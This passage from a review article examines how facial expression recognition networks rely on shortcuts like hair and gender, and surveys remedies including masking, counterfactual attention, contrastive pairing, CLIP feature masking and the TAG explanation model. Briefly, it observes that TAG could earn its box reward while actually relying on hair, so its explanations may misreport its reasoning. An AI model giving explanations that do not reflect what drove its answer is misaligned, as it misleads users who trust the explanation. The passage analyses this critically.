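For pneumonia, the network with the best map did no better than guessing, and the most accurate network had a slightly worse map than the ordinarily trained one. An engineer who chose a pneumonia network by its map would therefore have picked the wrong one. For the heart, scrambling gave the highest AUC without improving the map. Viviano and colleagues used small datasets and extreme reversals, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions about other settings.

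Training on explanation maps may work better when the explanations are also trained to be robust. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) take this approach in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, accepting that ordinary maps are a poor training signal. They report 20% fewer errors than earlier methods of this kind.

### Cropping and masking the picture

An alternative is to remove everything outside the face from the images, both before training and when the trained network is used. This needs no new loss function, and it guarantees that the network can't rely on hair or background, which attention maps can't guarantee.

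Even a very tight crop can keep much of the useful information. Shu and colleagues, who named hairstyle as a shortcut in contrastive learning, tested features taken only from the eyes and mouth. A simple classifier using these features was 51% accurate on AffectNet's eight categories, compared with 53% using whole-face features learned by SimCLR, a standard contrastive method. The comparison is rough because the two sets of features came from different networks.

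Cropping to the eyes and mouth removes evidence needed to recognize some expressions. It would lose most of the wrinkled nose in disgust, the raised cheeks in happiness and the raised chin in sadness. Belharbi and colleagues also point out that cropping around landmarks requires very accurate landmarks. This could create a new gap between groups, because landmark software sometimes misplaces points on patients with facial palsy. A crop that missed the drooping corner of a patient's mouth would remove movement the network should measure.

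The outline of a mask can also reveal hair. If software cuts exactly along the hairline, the outline still shows whether the person has a fringe. A fixed oval avoids this but will include some hair on one face and cut off part of the chin on another. A mask that removes too much can also greatly reduce performance. In Viviano's X-ray experiments, when the training data contained no misleading pattern, scrambling everything outside the marked region lowered the AUC for pneumonia from 0.76 to 0.50, while penalising the map hardly affected it.

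Cropping also leaves make-up, stubble, wrinkles and skin tone in the image. Features from the eyes and mouth alone still scored 45.5% in Shu and colleagues' face recognition test, compared with 63.5% for SimCLR's features from whole faces.

Objects that cover the face need a different masking method. Hayashi, Ono and colleagues (2023), in *Facial Expression Recognition with Face Mask using Attention Mechanism*, pasted surgical-style masks onto RAF-DB photographs. They first trained a network to detect the masks, which gave them an attention map centred on the eyes. They then multiplied a second network's features by this map to suppress the mask and the background. Accuracy on four expressions rose from 84.4% to 86.7%, or about nine more correct answers on the 400 test pictures. Rerunning the network with each mask recoloured would have shown whether the masks still affected its answers.

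### Comparing learned attention with random attention

Counterfactual attention, unlike guided attention and masks, does not require someone to decide which regions should count. It applies to networks with an attention mechanism, which gives each part of the picture a weight and combines the parts accordingly. Researchers replace the learned weights with others, measure how much the prediction changes, and train the network on the difference. *Counterfactual Attention Learning for Fine-Grained Visual Categorization and Re-identification* (2021) compared several replacements, including random, equal and reversed weights, on the task of telling apart kinds of birds, cars and aircraft.

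*CA-FER* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) brought the idea to FER to reduce spurious correlations. Its learnable mechanism also encourages the network to use diverse features. The method outperformed earlier ones on one synthetic dataset and four public datasets.

Rašajski, Makantasis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Supervision of Attention for Affective Behaviour Analysis*, use a simple version with random weights. If a is the learned attention and ã the random one, they calculate

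difference = prediction(a) − prediction(ã)

and add a second loss, which is low when this difference alone points to the correct label. Suppose two networks give the following scores to a happy face.

| | Happiness | Anger |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1, learned attention | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Network 1, random attention | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Network 1, difference | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Network 2, learned attention | 3.0 | 1.0 |
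| Network 2, random attention | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Network 2, difference | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Both networks classify the face as happy. But the first would do so wherever its attention was, so its difference gives happiness a probability of only 50%, for a loss of 0.69. The second network's difference gives 88%, for a loss of 0.13. Training therefore favours networks whose attention contributes to the right answer.

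The method does not tie the attention to the face. If long hair predicts happiness in the training data, attention on the hair will also do much better than random attention, and the second loss will be just as low. The method can discourage attention to regions that don't help predict the label, which by definition excludes shortcuts.

Rašajski and colleagues tested their version only on Aff-Wild2, a collection of video frames. The score is the sum of the results for three tasks, with a maximum of 3. Adding the counterfactual step raised the average score over five splits of the data from 0.86 to 0.90 with one pretrained network and from 1.13 to 1.16 with another. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.10 or wider. Comparing the results with and without the step on each split would be a more sensitive test, but they report only averages for this comparison.

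The results for CA-FER cover more datasets, but higher accuracy on public data can't show that a model has stopped using a shortcut if the test pictures contain it too. A synthetic dataset can show this if its makers control which cue appears with each label and reverse the pairing for the test. *CausalAffect* (2025) applies a related intervention to a network's features and reports the best results so far on six benchmarks for action units and expressions, but these results also leave open whether the network still uses shortcuts.

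### Making hair useless for matching

Since contrastive learning can teach a network to match photographs by hair, Shu and colleagues changed which pairs count as a match. They used VoxCeleb1, a collection of YouTube videos of 1,251 celebrities without emotion labels, and made four changes:

- A matching pair consists of two frames up to a second apart, when the expression has probably changed little.
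- In half of the matching pairs, software pastes the face onto another person's head, so the two pictures share an expression but have different hair.
- Two frames of the same person at least three seconds apart count as different, although the hair is the same.
- If two people's eyes and mouths look very similar, their pictures count as an additional match.

The face swap is the most direct way to discourage a model from relying on hair. But it transfers the eyes, nose and mouth, so make-up and wrinkles are carried over with the expression, and the model can still use them for matching. The third change can also fail, since someone may still be smiling three seconds later.

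After further training with emotion labels, accuracy was 59.3% on AffectNet, compared with 57.7% for SimCLR, and 71.7% on FER2013, compared with 68.5% for SimCLR.

Shu and colleagues also checked whether the network had lost information about identity by testing its features on face recognition before training it with emotion labels. The score fell from 63.5% with SimCLR to 56.5% with all four changes. Most of the drop came with the face swap. With the time-based changes alone, the score was 63.9%.

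The amount of identity information that remains is unclear. The researchers call the test verification, which normally means judging whether two pictures show the same person, so guessing would score 50%. But the crops of eyes and mouth scored 45.5%, so guessing probably scores lower here and much of the information is still there. The test also measures what the features contain, which may differ from what the classifier uses. The last stage of training brings back the emotion labels, so if long hair is correlated with happiness in AffectNet, the network can learn the shortcut again. Nobody repeated the face recognition test after that stage.

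Shu and colleagues also suggest that too much contrastive training makes a network learn identity. When they trained SimCLR for 150 rounds instead of 50, its later accuracy on expressions fell from 57.7% to 55.5%. But its face recognition score barely changed, from 61.6% to 61.4%, so something else may have caused the fall. *Decoupling Identity Confounders for Enhanced Facial Expression Recognition* addresses the same problem by training the network to keep identity and expression features apart, using a statistical measure of how much information they share.

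### Selecting features from CLIP

*Generalizable Facial Expression Recognition* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) studies how well a network trained on one dataset works on others. Its method starts with CLIP, which turns each face into 512 numbers and stays fixed during training. A second network, ResNet-18, takes the same picture and outputs 512 weights between 0 and 1. Multiplying each CLIP number by its weight keeps some features and suppresses others. For example, a feature with a value of 2.0 and a weight of 0.95 becomes 1.9, while one with a value of 1.5 and a weight of 0.05 drops to 0.075.

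To keep the second network from overfitting, they also divide the 512 features into seven groups, one for each expression, and train the largest value in each group to serve as that expression's score. The table shows accuracy after training only on RAF-DB. SFEW and MMA are other expression datasets.

| Method | FER+ | AffectNet | SFEW | MMA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 alone | 58.1% | 43.3% | 42.8% | 42.6% | 46.7% |
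| ResNet-18 and CLIP features, no mask | 59.7% | 44.3% | 41.3% | 44.6% | 47.5% |
| ResNet-18 masking CLIP features | 73.2% | 45.9% | 52.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% |
| ResNet-50 alone | 70.1% | 47.5% | 49.9% | 48.9% | 54.1% |
| ResNet-50 masking CLIP features | 75.3% | 47.5% | 51.1% | 57.5% | 57.8% |

On RAF-DB itself, all five were between 88% and 89.1% accurate, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the differences. The comparison in the second row shows that the mask matters and that adding CLIP's features is not enough.

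However, much of the mask's gain depends on the network it is added to. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raises the average by 7.4 points, and the mask then adds only 3.7. With MobileNet, a small network, the mask adds 1.9 points.

This is the strongest evidence of generalisation among the FER methods discussed here, because the network was not trained on any pictures from the other four datasets. It doesn't show which cues the network stopped relying on. The gain with ResNet-18 was 15 points on FER+, whose pictures are small and greyscale, and less than 3 on AffectNet, so better handling of poor images may explain part of the gain. The network can also keep using a shortcut if the datasets share it. Women are more likely than men to be labelled happy in both RAF-DB and AffectNet, so a network that used gender could do well on both.

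The word "mask" may also mislead, because the mask selects entries in a list of features and does not cover any part of the picture. CLIP's features describe hair and background as well as faces, and a single feature may respond to several of these. Zhang and colleagues did not edit any faces or compare groups.

### Explanations that point to action units

Vision-language models can explain their answers, but a fluent explanation may have little to do with the picture. In *TAG*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained one such model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to support its explanation with up to three boxes on the face. The model describes the whole face, gives the coordinates of each box and what is visible there, and then names the expression.

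Lin and colleagues first trained TAG on about 318,000 sample explanations for pictures from AffectNet, FER+ and RAF-DB. Software located the action units, and a larger model wrote the explanations. If the larger model chose the wrong expression, the program removed that option and asked again, until the model chose the right one or ran out of options. Some samples therefore justify a label that the larger model reached only by elimination, and they may teach TAG to justify labels as much as to identify them.

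The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several responses and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. A response earns separate rewards for the correct label, the correct format and its boxes. The program calculates each box's overlap with the closest action unit found by detection software, using the same formula as Gaya-Morey and colleagues. If the model draws k boxes and the software finds n active units, the reward for the boxes is the average of the best min(n, k) overlaps, so drawing extra boxes gains little. For example, if three boxes overlap by 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1 and there are two active units, the reward is 0.6.

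| Training | Accuracy on RAF-DB | Overlap of boxes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | – |
| Sample explanations | 89.0% | 46.7% |
| Plus rewards for label and format | 90.2% | 43.5% |
| Plus reward for boxes | 92.8% | 60.2% |

Rewarding only the label and format made the answers better but the boxes worse, so a model's explanations can be a poor guide to the quality of its answers. The box reward improved both. Lin and colleagues also checked the boxes against OpenFace, which they had not used in training, to make sure that the model had not just learned the quirks of one detector. The overlap was 61.8%. In a separate comparison at the first stage, removing the boxes from the sample explanations lowered scores by about two percentage points on each of the three datasets.

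TAG's accuracy averaged 83.8% over those datasets, compared with 83.7% for POSTER, a conventional network that gives no explanation. Lin and colleagues also ran the model's second training stage on one dataset and tested it on the others, where accuracy rose by 0.5 to 1.5 points. But the first stage had used pictures from all three datasets, so this was not a test on unfamiliar data.

The boxes do not limit what the model uses, because it processes the whole picture, hair included, and writes the coordinates as text. It is rewarded for placing boxes on active parts of the face, whether or not its answer depends on them. A model could therefore recognise happiness by the hair, draw an accurate box around the smile and receive the full reward. If the explanation is true, covering the boxed regions should change the answer and changing the hair should not, but Lin and colleagues tested neither.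 Five people preferred TAG's responses in 66% of cases and the untrained Qwen model's in 13%, but they were judging whether the explanation was convincing and the answer correct, not whether the model had relied on the boxed regions.

### Testing whether the shortcut is gone

*Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) uses a setup that would suit all these methods. A network learns to detect smiles in CelebA, where blond hair is correlated with smiling, and the test pictures are divided into four groups by hair colour and smile. The figures below are invented to illustrate an ordinary network and two possible remedies.

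| Group | Pictures | Ordinary network | Remedy A | Remedy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond, smiling | 400 | 98% | 99% | 90% |
| Blond, not smiling | 100 | 50% | 52% | 85% |
| Not blond, smiling | 100 | 50% | 52% | 85% |
| Not blond, not smiling | 400 | 98% | 99% | 90% |
| All | 1,000 | 88.4% | 89.6% | 89.0% |

Remedy A has the highest overall accuracy but barely reduces the model's reliance on non-facial cues, while Remedy B removes most of it. Most of these studies report a gain of one or two points on the usual test set, which could come from either kind of remedy.

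The second check is to edit the hair in each test picture, copy the original face back in, and compare how many of the network's predictions change with and without the remedy. If the remedy trains on edited pictures, the test should use different editing software, because the network may have learned to recognise traces left by the software used in training. This precaution applies to *Counterfactual Fairness for Facial Expression Recognition*, in which Cheong and colleagues use counterfactual images before, during and after training to reduce differences between groups.

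Gender needs a separate test because copying the face back in would restore most of the gender cue. Rendered male and female heads that make identical movements would work better. For real photographs, researchers should count missed expressions and false alarms separately for men and women. They should use labels from trained coders, since biased labels would penalise a method that removed a gender shortcut.

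Belharbi et al. and Zhang et al. have both published their code, so other researchers could run these tests on networks trained with and without each method.
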